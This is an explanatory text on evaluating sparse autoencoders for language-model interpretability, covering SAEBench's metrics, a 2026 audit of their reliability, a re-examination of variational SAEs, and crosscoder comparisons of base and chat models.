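Similar directions may also reflect related concepts that should have separate latents. In one SAE on Pythia-160M, a latent for "they" and a latent for "he" and "she" have a decoder cosine of 0.76 but never fired together in a fresh sample of text. Zhang and Wang cite them as an example of latents that fire separately and have related meanings, but a model needs to distinguish singular from plural to choose the right verb.

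They also had a language model judge every pair in their sample whose latents had similar directions but fired separately. The model judged each pair twice and was not told which pairs were controls. It identified the latents as different subclasses of one broader concept in both judgements for 15.8 per cent of these pairs, compared with 3.3 per cent of controls. But for more than half of the pairs, it found too little evidence to decide in at least one judgement, so it is unclear how many are needless copies.

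Related latents can be desirable. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) study SAEs trained on image models. In these SAEs, a general latent for birds may have more specific relatives for chickens, hens and roosters. They require the specific latents under one general concept to resemble one another and to fire together with the general one. A researcher counting similar directions or overlapping firing could mistake such a hierarchy for redundancy.

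Similar directions alone do not establish a hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues tested a Matching Pursuit SAE, whose training discourages similar latents from firing together. On one image model, they found no hierarchy when they looked for latents that fire together. A cosine-based measure did produce one, but its supposedly general latents were almost never more general than the latents below them.

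One way to tell whether two latents are copies or represent related concepts is to merge them and measure what is lost. If two latents with cosine $c$ never fire together, replacing both with one latent pointing halfway between them loses a fraction $(1-c)/2$ of the squared length of each one's output. The loss is 5 per cent at a cosine of 0.9, 13 per cent for the pair for "the" and "whose", and 15 per cent at the threshold of 0.7. The lost part could be noise or the information that distinguishes "they" from "she", so the test also has to measure how much the merger changes the model's predictions.

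## SAEBench and the 2026 audit of its metrics

Researchers can compute explained variance, L0, dead latents and redundancy without knowing what any latent represents. SAEBench adds tests that start from concepts people have labelled, such as someone's profession or the language of a text, and measure how cleanly an SAE separates them. Karvonen and colleagues built it because they doubted that better reconstruction reliably makes an SAE more useful, and it became the standard suite for comparing SAE designs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a May 2026 audit by SAEBench co-author David Chanin, advises researchers to stop using two of SAEBench's eight metrics.

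### One training recipe for seven designs

Scores from different papers usually come from SAEs with different training data and training lengths. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by training more than 200 SAEs, all on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. They compared the ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs, as well as Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, and P-annealing, which gradually replaces the L1 penalty with one closer to a count of active latents. Each design came in three widths, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. The activations came from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or of the much smaller Pythia-160M.

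This removes many, but not all, of the differences that make published comparisons unfair. Designs with a sparsity penalty miss their L0 targets by varying amounts. Wider SAEs also have more weights to train on the same number of tokens, so a poor score at 65,000 latents could partly reflect too little training.

One of the eight metrics, loss recovered, measures reconstruction and uses zeros as its reference. The code also reports explained variance, using the formula that StefanHex questioned. The absorption score now measures how much of a first letter's representation comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter. For the unlearning score, the suite finds latents that fire on text about dangerous biology and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. It then records how far the model's accuracy on biology questions falls, counting only settings that keep its accuracy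 on unrelated questions above 99 per cent. The audit concentrates on the other five metrics.

### How the five scores work

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can identify a concept, such as whether a passage is in French. The suite averages each latent's value within each passage, then finds the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between passages with and without the concept. A simple classifier learns to detect the concept from those $k$ values alone, and the score is its accuracy on new passages. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets and focus on $k = 1$. After publication, the suite gained a variant called sae-probes, which has 113 tasks and tunes each classifier by cross-validation. The same tasks are also available in a separate package, the *SAE Probes Benchmark*.

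Automated interpretation works much like the description test that Quirke and colleagues used on binary latents. For each of 1,000 live latents, the language model GPT-4o mini writes a description from passages on which the latent fires. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 unlabelled passages activate the latent. Four of these are passages on which the latent fires, and ten are random. The score is the accuracy of the predictions. Answering "no" every time would be right for about ten of the 14 passages, so even a useless description can score about 0.71.

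RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact in the model's output without disturbing related facts. For example, an edit may aim to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. The suite runs "Paris" and "Tokyo" through the SAE, copies the values of certain latents from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the altered reconstruction back into the model. A training procedure chooses which latents to copy. The cause score measures how often the targeted fact changes, the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same, and the disentanglement score is the average of the two. A supervised method that learns its own directions reached 0.87, a rough upper limit.

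Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. Suppose every professor in its training data is male and every nurse is female. The classifier can then tell the professions apart partly by gender, and it makes mistakes on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses. The suite trains a second classifier to detect gender, finds the $n$ latents that contribute most to it, and sets them to zero. If these latents carry gender and nothing else, the first classifier should now do better on the balanced set. Its accuracy before and after this ablation is $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$, and a classifier trained directly on the intended concept has accuracy $A_{\text{oracle}}$:

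$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

If the three accuracies are 65 per cent before, 77 per cent after and 95 per cent for the oracle, the SAE scores 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) doesn't need a misleading dataset. The suite trains one classifier, or probe, for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists. It then sets the $n$ latents most important to one class to zero and records how much accuracy every probe loses. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the loss for class $j$'s probe when the latents for class $i$ are off, then

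$$\mathrm{TPP} = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\,\Delta_{ii} - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\,\Delta_{ij}.$$

If accuracy falls by 12 percentage points on the intended probe and 2 on the others, the TPP is 0.10. The SAEBench paper prints the formula with changes in accuracy instead of drops, which would make a good SAE's score negative.

For both SCR and TPP, the suite adds the SAE's original reconstruction error back after the ablation, so a poor reconstruction does not directly lower the score. The score depends on how many latents are ablated. Karvonen and colleagues tried values from 5 to 500 and used 20 for their main results because a person could still inspect that many latents by hand.

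### Worse reconstruction, better separation

The main result was that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse than the leading designs but separate concepts better. On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the highest loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. With 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs led on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and were best or nearly best on sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues reported a lead of 30 to 40 per cent on SCR and absorption.

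Above an L0 of 200, however, Matryoshka SAEs often did no better than other designs, and wide ReLU SAEs had the highest sparse probing scores with a single latent. In their announcement of the results, Karvonen and colleagues also noted that Matryoshka's lead may shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries. As width increased, absorption got worse for most designs and SCR usually fell, while Matryoshka SAEs lost little on absorption and generally improved on SCR. The researchers suggested this was likely because wider dictionaries split general concepts into many specific latents, which Matryoshka training discourages.

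On Pythia-160M, the lead on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues attributed this to the model, which may be too small to represent professions and demographic groups well. That is reasonable, but it means a low score can reflect the language model as well as the SAE. In a related experiment with Pythia-1B, SAEs trained on a version of the model with random weights scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the real model. Karvonen and colleagues replied that TPP compares SAEs on the same model, and that probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy. Their explanation may be right, but TPP still can't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

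SAEBench also does not combine its eight metrics into one score, because they have different scales and noise levels, and the weights would depend on whether a researcher cares more about, for example, reconstruction or interpretability. No single L0 was best for every metric. TPP and RAVEL scores were better at an L0 above 400, while lower values often helped automated interpretation.

### Five runs on one SAE

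Chanin first checked how much the scores vary across repeated evaluations of the same SAE. The SAE had about 65,000 latents and came from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 2 models. Chanin ran each evaluation five times with different random seeds, which affect choices such as which examples the suite samples, so any difference between the runs is measurement noise.

The spread of the five runs gives a minimum reliable difference for comparing two SAEs that have had one run each. If a single run has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. Chanin had only an estimate $s$ of $\sigma$ from five runs, so the calculation uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has a cutoff of about 2.78 for 95 per cent confidence:

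$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

Two equally good SAEs should differ by more than this only about 5 per cent of the time. The values below use Chanin's standard deviations:

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
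| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 20 ablated latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 ablated latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 20 ablated latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| TPP, 500 ablated latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

TPP is the worst case. With 20 ablated latents, its minimum reliable difference is larger than the score itself, so a rival SAE would have to score more than twice as high for a single run to show that it is better. The same is true with ten ablated latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting. SCR with 20 latents is much steadier. A Matryoshka SAE that scored 30 per cent higher than this one would lead by about 0.08, well above the minimum reliable difference of 0.031.

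RAVEL's disentanglement score is the average of a cause score and an isolation score. Those two scores each vary by almost 0.02 between runs, but their average varies by only 0.001, so a run that changes the targeted fact more often must also disturb the other facts more often. The latent-selection procedure seems to produce a different balance between the two scores each time. Researchers can therefore rely on the average far more than on either score alone.

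Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. Chanin puts it at roughly $1.6\,s$ for three runs and $1.0\,s$ for five, but the audit's own formula gives about $2.3\,s$ and $1.5\,s$. The standard deviations are rough, since with five runs the true $\sigma$ could be about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. They also vary by SAE. For SCR with 500 latents, the standard deviation was 6 per cent of the mean on this SAE but 27 per cent on one for GPT-2.

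On a smaller Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin's averages were within 0.012 of the published SAEBench scores, except for SCR with 500 latents, where the average was 0.042 lower. A difference in set-up therefore does not explain the noise.

### Scores that fall during training

A steady score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin ran a second test. He trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens each, with 50 or 100 active latents, and ran the suite on checkpoints during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL disentanglement improved with more training. But with 500 ablated latents, SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs, so relying on either score would mean stopping training early.

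Whether a score rises or falls during training can depend on how many latents the suite ablates. TPP rose for all four SAEs when the suite ablated ten latents and fell for all four when it ablated 50 or more. With 20 ablated latents, SCR fell by about 0.07 per billion tokens for both BatchTopK SAEs but rose slightly for the Matryoshka SAE with 50 active latents. The size of a Matryoshka SAE's lead on SCR may therefore depend on how long the SAEs were trained.

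A score that falls during training may be accurate, because an SAE could get worse at separating concepts even as its reconstructions improve. Karvonen and colleagues suggested that splitting general concepts into specific latents lowers SCR in wide dictionaries, and the same splitting could happen during training. On a real model, nobody can tell whether the score fell because the SAE got worse or because the metric is flawed.

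The four SAEs differed enough that their scores on several metrics were distinguishable. Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for mean squared error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, and between 3.5 and 3.9 for SCR with 20 or fewer ablated latents. It was only 1.8 for automated interpretation, even though that metric varied little between repeated runs on one SAE, because the different SAEs' scores were so close together that even small fluctuations could obscure the differences.

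### When the SAEs are nearly the same

Most proposed improvements are smaller than the step from BatchTopK to Matryoshka. To test whether the suite can detect these smaller changes, Chanin trained four variants of one Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested parts each training step used, from one to four. Each variant was trained with three random seeds, for 12 SAEs in total.

With three runs per variant, Chanin could split the variance of each score into three parts: $V_{\text{variant}}$ for differences between the variants' averages, $V_{\text{seed}}$ for differences between training runs of the same variant, and $V_{\text{snap}}$ for changes from checkpoint to checkpoint within a run. The share that matters for choosing a design is

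$$\frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{snap}}}.$$

In simulations with no real difference between the variants, this share exceeded 20 per cent less than once in a thousand trials. With the real SAEs, it exceeded 20 per cent for only seven of the 34 scores: mean squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity, the fraction of live latents, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement. The audit calls the first four reconstruction metrics, although the fraction of live latents doesn't measure reconstruction and the other three measure nearly the same thing. Only the remaining three scores, which come from two tests, could separate the variants by anything beyond reconstruction and liveness.

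For SCR with 20 ablated latents, the variant accounted for 15 per cent of the variance and the training seed for 68 per cent. For ordinary sparse probing with one latent, the figures were 5 and 71 per cent. A ranking by either score, with one training run per variant, would therefore mostly reflect the seeds. The minimum reliable difference doesn't include this variation between training runs, because it comes from repeated tests of one SAE.

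On nine of the 34 scores, a different variant was best for each of the three seeds. That is fewer than the 13 or so expected by chance, since three random picks from four variants all differ 38 per cent of the time.

The variants may also be equally good at everything except reconstruction, in which case the other metrics should not distinguish them. The result shows that the suite rarely identifies a best one among SAEs this similar, but not whether one of them is in fact better. The metrics also agreed more with each other on the four very different SAEs, where their average rank correlation was 0.44, than on the Matryoshka variants, where it was 0.08.

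### A test with known features

To find out whether the metrics or the SAEs are at fault, Chanin needed SAEs of known quality and turned to *SynthSAEBench*, whose artificial activations come from a known list of features. Each of its 16,384 features has a direction $d_i$, and an activation is the sum

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b,$$

where $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, or zero if it is absent, and $b$ is a constant. About 34 features are present at a time. The commonest have a base probability of 0.4 and the rarest of 0.0005. Two thirds of the features belong to trees that imitate the way "golden retriever" implies "dog" and "dog" implies "animal". A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is, and features with the same parent never occur together.

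The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably can't represent everything either. Two scores compare it with the truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, so as to maximise the total similarity, and averages the absolute cosine between each latent's decoder direction $w_j$ and its feature's direction:

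$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096} \sum_{\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|.$$

The F1 score here treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best.

These measures support SAEBench's main result without using any of its metrics. The benchmark's documentation, *SynthSAEBench*, compares designs at two sparsity levels:

| SAE | L0 | F1 | MCC | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 25 | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
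| BatchTopK | 25 | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.860 | 0.746 | 0.770 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.818 | 0.753 | 0.789 |

Matryoshka SAEs have the higher F1 at both levels despite their worse reconstruction. They lead in MCC only at an L0 of 25 and trail at 20, where many of their latents are dead. The feature trees may favour them, because Matryoshka training is meant for concepts arranged from general to specific. How far real networks organise their features this way is unknown. Even the best SAE scored well below simple supervised classifiers, which had an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so those features were detectable.

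For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven sparsity levels, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A good metric should rank the 35 SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC or F1.

Sparse probing tracked MCC reasonably well, with a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.87 on features that the SAEs had room to learn and on combinations that included such features. But on single features, with 16 latents, the task was too easy to show which of the better SAEs was best. Almost every SAE had an accuracy above 99 per cent, although MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

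TPP with ten ablated latents had a correlation of −0.03 with MCC and −0.69 with F1. Its correlation with MCC rose to 0.60 with 500 ablated latents, the setting where TPP had fallen during training on Gemma. TPP also tracked MCC more closely on features too rare for the SAEs to represent than on features they could learn, the opposite of what a good metric should do.

SCR did better when few latents were ablated. Its correlation with MCC was 0.65 with ten ablated latents and stayed positive up to 20. The correlation was −0.31 with 50 and −0.64 with 500, so at those settings SAEs with more accurate latents tended to score lower.

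Chanin also built a perfect oracle, an SAE with the true directions of the first 4,096 features and exactly the right value for each, so its MCC and F1 are both 1. On SCR with ten ablated latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the oracle. The audit does not explain why, but a likely cause is the fixed number of ablations. The oracle represents a single spurious feature with one latent, so the other nine ablations delete correct information about something else. An SAE that spreads the feature over several latents wastes fewer ablations. With 500 ablations, the oracle would waste many more, which could also explain the negative correlation.

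The audit also argues that SCR is fragile because its correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variants of the artificial data. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each variant had only five trained SAEs, and a true correlation of 0.65 could easily produce either value in a sample that small. The failures of the oracle and of the larger settings are more convincing evidence.

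### The metrics that ignore the decoder

Chanin recommends sae-probes as the most reliable metric in the audit, but sae-probes can't detect a broken decoder. In one experiment, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired on the same text as before but wrote another latent's direction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, the automated interpretation score stayed at 0.790, and the ordinary sparse probing score changed by 0.001. All three metrics depend only on when and how strongly latents fire, not on the directions they write.

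RAVEL disentanglement fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR with ten ablated latents fell from 0.208 to about zero. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, but this drop is less certain because there were only three runs and the intact SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029. Researchers who follow the advice to avoid SCR and TPP therefore lose two of the tests that depend on the decoder. RAVEL can partly replace them, but the suite's version works only on Gemma 2 2B.

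Chanin also replaced the SAE with a random one of the same sparsity. The random SAE still scored 0.745 on sae-probes and 0.694 on automated interpretation, where always answering "no" is expected to score 0.71. The intact SAE scored 0.790 on automated interpretation, only 0.096 more than the random one, so comparisons should include a random SAE as a baseline.

### Which SAEBench conclusions hold up

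The finding that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse is secure, because mean squared error and explained variance were among the scores that separated the SAEs most clearly in both of the audit's training experiments. Their lead on RAVEL is the best remaining evidence from a language model that they separate concepts better. The RAVEL score is precise and depends on the decoder, but nobody has checked it against known features. Their lead on absorption also remains, but only because the audit did not cover that metric. Absorption can look low when many latents are dead, as the reversal for ReLU SAEs suggests, so this lead needs a check on the number of live latents.

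The lead on SCR is harder to judge. The gap of 30 to 40 per cent is too large to be noise between repeated runs, and with 20 ablated latents the score still rose with MCC on the artificial data, so the gap probably reflects a real difference between the designs. But SCR ranks a perfect dictionary below imperfect ones, so it can't be used to measure how much better one design is. The lead on TPP is weak evidence, because at the same setting the noise is as large as the score. The sparse probing results are also weak evidence, since the scores fell within a narrow range and depended heavily on the training seed.

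The claim that wider dictionaries separate concepts less well relied mainly on SCR and absorption, with TPP showing the same trend on Google's SAEs. Without SCR and TPP, it depends on absorption alone, which tests only first letters. The preference for an L0 above 400 came mostly from TPP. RAVEL also shows this preference, so it may be real, but the evidence is now weaker. The decision not to publish a single score looks better after the audit, because an average would have mixed precise metrics with ones that are mostly noise.

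These judgements depend on a small number of SAEs. The four very different ones had one training run each, all the SAEs in the training experiments were trained on one layer of one language model, and the Matryoshka variants were trained on only 300 million tokens. The audit could not use the artificial data to test automated interpretation, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real model. It also did not cover unlearning.

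In the artificial data, every feature is also a single direction. Some features of real networks may not be single directions, and a metric could behave differently on them. Results also vary between artificial set-ups. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. *SynthSAEBench* shares an author with both SAEBench and the audit, so its support for the Matryoshka result is not fully independent.

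The other SAEBench authors do not appear to have published a reply. The frozen version of SAEBench still reproduces the paper's SCR and TPP scores. Chanin sees the two main design choices in sae-probes, many datasets and cross-validated classifiers, as a model for improving the other metrics. Another suggestion is to replace random sampling of latents with a repeatable selection.

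## The variational autoencoder: a reported win re-examined by its authors

SCR and TPP can make a design look promising even when it reconstructs badly. In September 2025, Baker and Li compared a TopK SAE with a variational SAE, a design meant to add random noise to its latents. The variational SAE explained less of the variance and had many more dead latents, but it scored higher on SCR at every sparsity they tested. They took this as a sign that its latents were more robust and more independent of one another. In November 2026 they released a new version of the paper, which tests whether the variational SAE scored well only because it had so few live latents, and whether the design differs from a TopK SAE with an extra penalty.

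### From random noise to a squared penalty

In a variational SAE, the encoder computes a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for latent $i$ instead of a single value, and the latent's value is drawn at random from the normal distribution with that mean and variance. TopK then keeps the $k$ values with the largest magnitudes. In an August forum post, Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) hypothesised that the sampling noise would blur each latent and that training would push latents apart to keep them from overlapping.

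The training loss has an extra term that pulls every latent towards a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This term is the KL divergence between the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\right).$$

If the variance is always 1, everything after $\mu_i^2$ cancels and the term becomes

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \mu_i^2 = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \mu \rVert^2.$$

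This is a penalty on the squared values of the latents and involves no randomness. Fixing the variance also removes the noise, because the released code draws random samples only when the SAE learns its variances. The variational SAE with fixed variance is therefore a TopK SAE with a squared penalty. Baker and Li checked this by loading identical weights into the training code for both models and computing the two losses on the same data. The losses differed by at most 3 parts in 10 million, which is rounding error.

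This undermines the original explanation of the results. Baker and colleagues had set the variance to 1 throughout. If their models came from the same code, as seems likely, no noise reached the latents, so noise can't have pushed them apart.

### Fewer latents and a better score

In the first version of the paper, 6,970 of the TopK SAE's latents were active in a sample of text, compared with 1,227 of the variational SAE's. Baker and Li listed two differences between the designs, the sampling procedure and the KL term. They judged that sampling was unlikely to matter, so they attributed the variational SAE's higher SCR to the KL term. This argument works only if the list is complete, but in their conclusion they mentioned another difference, suggesting that the gains "likely reflect reduced dictionary size".

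Baker and Li also misinterpreted the threshold in TPP. In SAEBench, it is the number of latents switched off, but they assumed that a higher threshold left only the strongly firing latents. The TopK SAE scored best at a threshold of about 8, while the variational SAE had a higher peak at about 64. They saw the later peak as evidence of robustness, but it means that the variational SAE needed about eight times as many ablations to reach its best score. This does little to suggest that a few dedicated latents represented each class.

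For the new version, Baker and Li rescored an existing pair of trained SAEs. Only 1,474 of the variational SAE's 8,192 latents were live. Ablating 20 latents removes 1.4 per cent of a dictionary with 1,474 latents but only 0.2 per cent of one with 8,192. If gender takes up 10 latents in the smaller dictionary and 50 in the larger, ablating 20 can remove all of it from the smaller but less than half from the larger.

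In SAEBench, too, SCR usually fell as dictionaries grew. Karvonen and colleagues considered whether this was only because they were ablating a smaller share of the larger dictionaries, but the decline persisted across a range of ablation counts.

To control for size, Baker and Li masked the TopK SAE by setting all but 1,474 of its latents to zero, then scored it again. If size alone explained the variational SAE's advantage, the masked TopK SAE should do at least as well.

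| Score | Variational SAE (1,474 live latents) | TopK SAE cut to 1,474 latents |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.102 | 0.020 |
| TPP | 0.106 | 0.191 |

The variational SAE still scored five times as high as the masked TopK SAE on SCR, so size does not seem to explain its advantage on that metric. On TPP, the masked TopK SAE scored much higher, so size could explain all of the variational SAE's advantage there.

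Baker and Li draw no conclusion from these conflicting results. Noise from repeated scoring probably didn't cause the conflict. On GPT-2 small, the smallest model in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a difference of 0.04 would be reliable for both scores at nearly every setting, and the gaps here are about 0.08. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern, because the test used only one trained SAE of each design. The audit doesn't settle which score to trust, since SCR tracked true quality better with few ablations and TPP did so with many.

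Masking also controls for only part of the effect of size. An SAE trained from the start with few latents might learn broad ones, such as a single latent for female pronouns. The masked TopK SAE keeps specific latents it learned as part of a large dictionary and loses related ones. If broad latents help on SCR, the masked SAE would miss that benefit despite having the right number of latents. Comparing the variational SAE with a TopK SAE trained at the smaller size would test this.

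The two SAEs also differed in that only the TopK SAE had the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. The first version attributed the variational SAE's dead latents to the KL term, but the missing auxiliary loss may have caused many of them. In Baker and Li's later runs, where both designs used that loss, the squared penalty left almost no latents near-dead. Those dictionaries had only 2,048 latents, so the result is not a direct test, but it makes the original explanation less convincing.

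### Five details that separated two equivalent models

If a variational SAE with fixed variance is a TopK SAE with a squared penalty, training both should give the same results, but at first it did not. The released variational SAE explained 88.9 per cent of the variance on average over six training runs, while the TopK SAE with the penalty explained 84.6 per cent. Anyone comparing the two would have credited the variational method with a gain of about four percentage points, even though the two papers' formulas give the same loss.

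Baker and Li traced the gap to five implementation details. The variational SAE phased in its penalty over the first 1,000 training steps and handled the encoder's bias differently. It also started with decoder directions of a different length, did not apply the same projection to the decoder's gradient, and drew its initial decoder weights from a normal distribution instead of a uniform one. They matched these details cumulatively, in a sequence they call a ladder:

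| Details matched | Explained variance | Latents below half the uniform rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-in, bias and initial decoder length | 82.8% | 18.2% |
| The same, plus gradient projection | about 84.2% | 22.0% |
| The same, plus distribution of initial weights | within 0.03 points of the target | within 0.6 points of the target |
| Target: TopK SAE with the squared penalty | 84.6% | 18.4% |

Matching another detail could bring one metric closer to its target while moving another away. With three details matched, latent use was almost exactly right, but explained variance was 1.8 points too low. Matching the fourth removed most of that gap but moved latent use away from its target. Researchers who stopped at either stage would have found a repeatable difference between two models with the same objective.

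To establish that these differences were repeatable, Baker and Li trained each configuration in the ladder 13 times with different random seeds. They compared configurations with a permutation test, which pools the 26 results, deals them at random into two groups of 13 and records the difference between the group averages. Four million shuffles show how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. With $n$ runs per configuration, the smallest p-value that this test can give is

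$$\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}},$$

because at most the original grouping and its mirror image are equally extreme. For 13 runs, this is about 2 in 10 million, which corresponds to slightly more than five standard deviations. For three runs it is 0.1, so a comparison with three seeds per method could never reach the usual 5 per cent level on this test, however large the difference.

With so many runs, the test can also detect differences too small to matter. Explained variance differed by about 0.1 percentage points between seeds, so the 1.8-point gap was 16.5 times the typical spread. Baker and Li point out that this ratio measures how cleanly two configurations separate and is little help in judging whether the difference is important.

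Once all five details matched, the p-value was 0.39 for explained variance and 0.07 for loss recovered, and neither measure of latent use differed significantly. Baker and Li describe this as a failure to detect a difference, which is weaker evidence than passing a formal equivalence test. But the same test had easily detected the earlier gaps, so any remaining difference in reconstruction must be small.

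They also changed each detail separately, along with a sixth, a ReLU that the released code applies to the mean. Each change shifted at least one metric by at least 7.3 times the seed-to-seed spread. But in a TopK SAE without the penalty, switching off the gradient projection had no detectable effect. A plausible reason is that training can lower a penalty on latent values by making the values smaller and the decoder directions longer, so anything that affects the decoder's length matters more. A researcher who ran only baseline experiments would not discover that the gradient projection needs controlling.

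### A correlation that changes sign at matched L0

When the variational SAE learns its own variances, the code does add noise, and reconstruction gets much worse. The variational SAE explained 32.9 per cent of the variance at the smallest KL weight tested and none at a weight 100 times as large, while a plain TopK SAE explained 90.0 per cent. Removing the KL term raised the variational SAE's figure only to 35.1 per cent, so sampling accounted for 96 per cent of the gap between it and the TopK SAE at the smallest KL weight.

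The damage comes largely from adding the noise before TopK chooses which latents to keep. In a TopK SAE trained without noise, the last latent selected was typically only 0.0001 larger than the first one left out. The noise in the sampled models was 80 to 540 times the gap at the cutoff, so running the same token through the same SAE twice could activate very different latents. In one configuration, the two sets had a Jaccard index of 0.109, close to the 0.067 expected by chance.

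With TopK and BatchTopK, reconstruction got worse as the selection became less stable. JumpReLU did not show this pattern when Baker and Li kept only the results with about the same L0, where the correlation between explained variance and the stability of the selection was −0.55. Across all the results the correlation was +0.96, but noise also changes how many latents cross JumpReLU's thresholds, so those results came from SAEs with different L0.

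L0 can create a strong correlation because it affects both quantities. If two passes each select $k$ latents at random from a dictionary of $d$, their expected Jaccard index is about

$$\frac{k}{2d-k}.$$

With 2,048 latents, this is 0.07 for 256 active latents and 0.14 for 512. More active latents usually improve reconstruction too. Stability and explained variance can therefore rise together even if neither affects the other.

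The matched result is too uncertain to show that stable selection makes reconstruction worse. It comes from only seven data points, and its approximate 95 per cent interval runs from −0.92 to +0.35. That interval excludes anything near the original +0.96, but part of the drop may simply be due to restricting L0, which also narrows the range of the other two quantities and so tends to pull their correlation towards zero.

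### How far the results extend

All the experiments used GELU-1L, a one-layer language model. In the ladder and the sampling experiments, 256 latents were active on each token, half the number of dimensions in the activation. Most published SAEs are much sparser, and the tiny gaps at the TopK cutoff may partly reflect this unusual setting. The small model is also a problem for the SCR and TPP scores, since even the larger Pythia-160M may be too small for such tests.

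The first version of the paper concluded that variational methods were "not a promising direction" for SAEs, but the experiments cover only one way of building a variational SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose VAEase, which differently combines an SAE with a variational autoencoder, the older type of network that the noise and the KL term come from. They report that VAEase learns sparser representations than either type at equal capacity. Another option would be to add the noise after TopK, where it could change the values of the selected latents but not which latents are selected.

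## Crosscoders: counting latents unique to a fine-tuned model

A crosscoder can rebuild the activations of two models from one dictionary, which makes a new kind of score possible. Developers usually make a chat model by fine-tuning a base model, which only continues text, with further training on conversations. Researchers can train a crosscoder on both models and count the latents that only the chat model uses. A higher count does not necessarily mean that the crosscoder found more of what fine-tuning added. In the most closely studied case, the crosscoder with by far the higher count had fewer latents that were really specific to the chat model.

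### The relative decoder norm

For each token, a crosscoder computes one value per latent from the activations of both models. Each latent has two directions, one for rebuilding the base activation and one for rebuilding the chat activation, and their lengths can differ. If a latent is no use for rebuilding the base activation, its base direction should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm compares the two lengths:

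$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right).$$

A latent's relative norm difference is 1 if its base direction has zero length, 0 if its chat direction does, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) classifies a latent as chat-only at 0.9 or above, base-only at 0.1 or below, and shared between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

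An L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder were trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Both had 73,728 latents and a target L0 of 100.

| Latents | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
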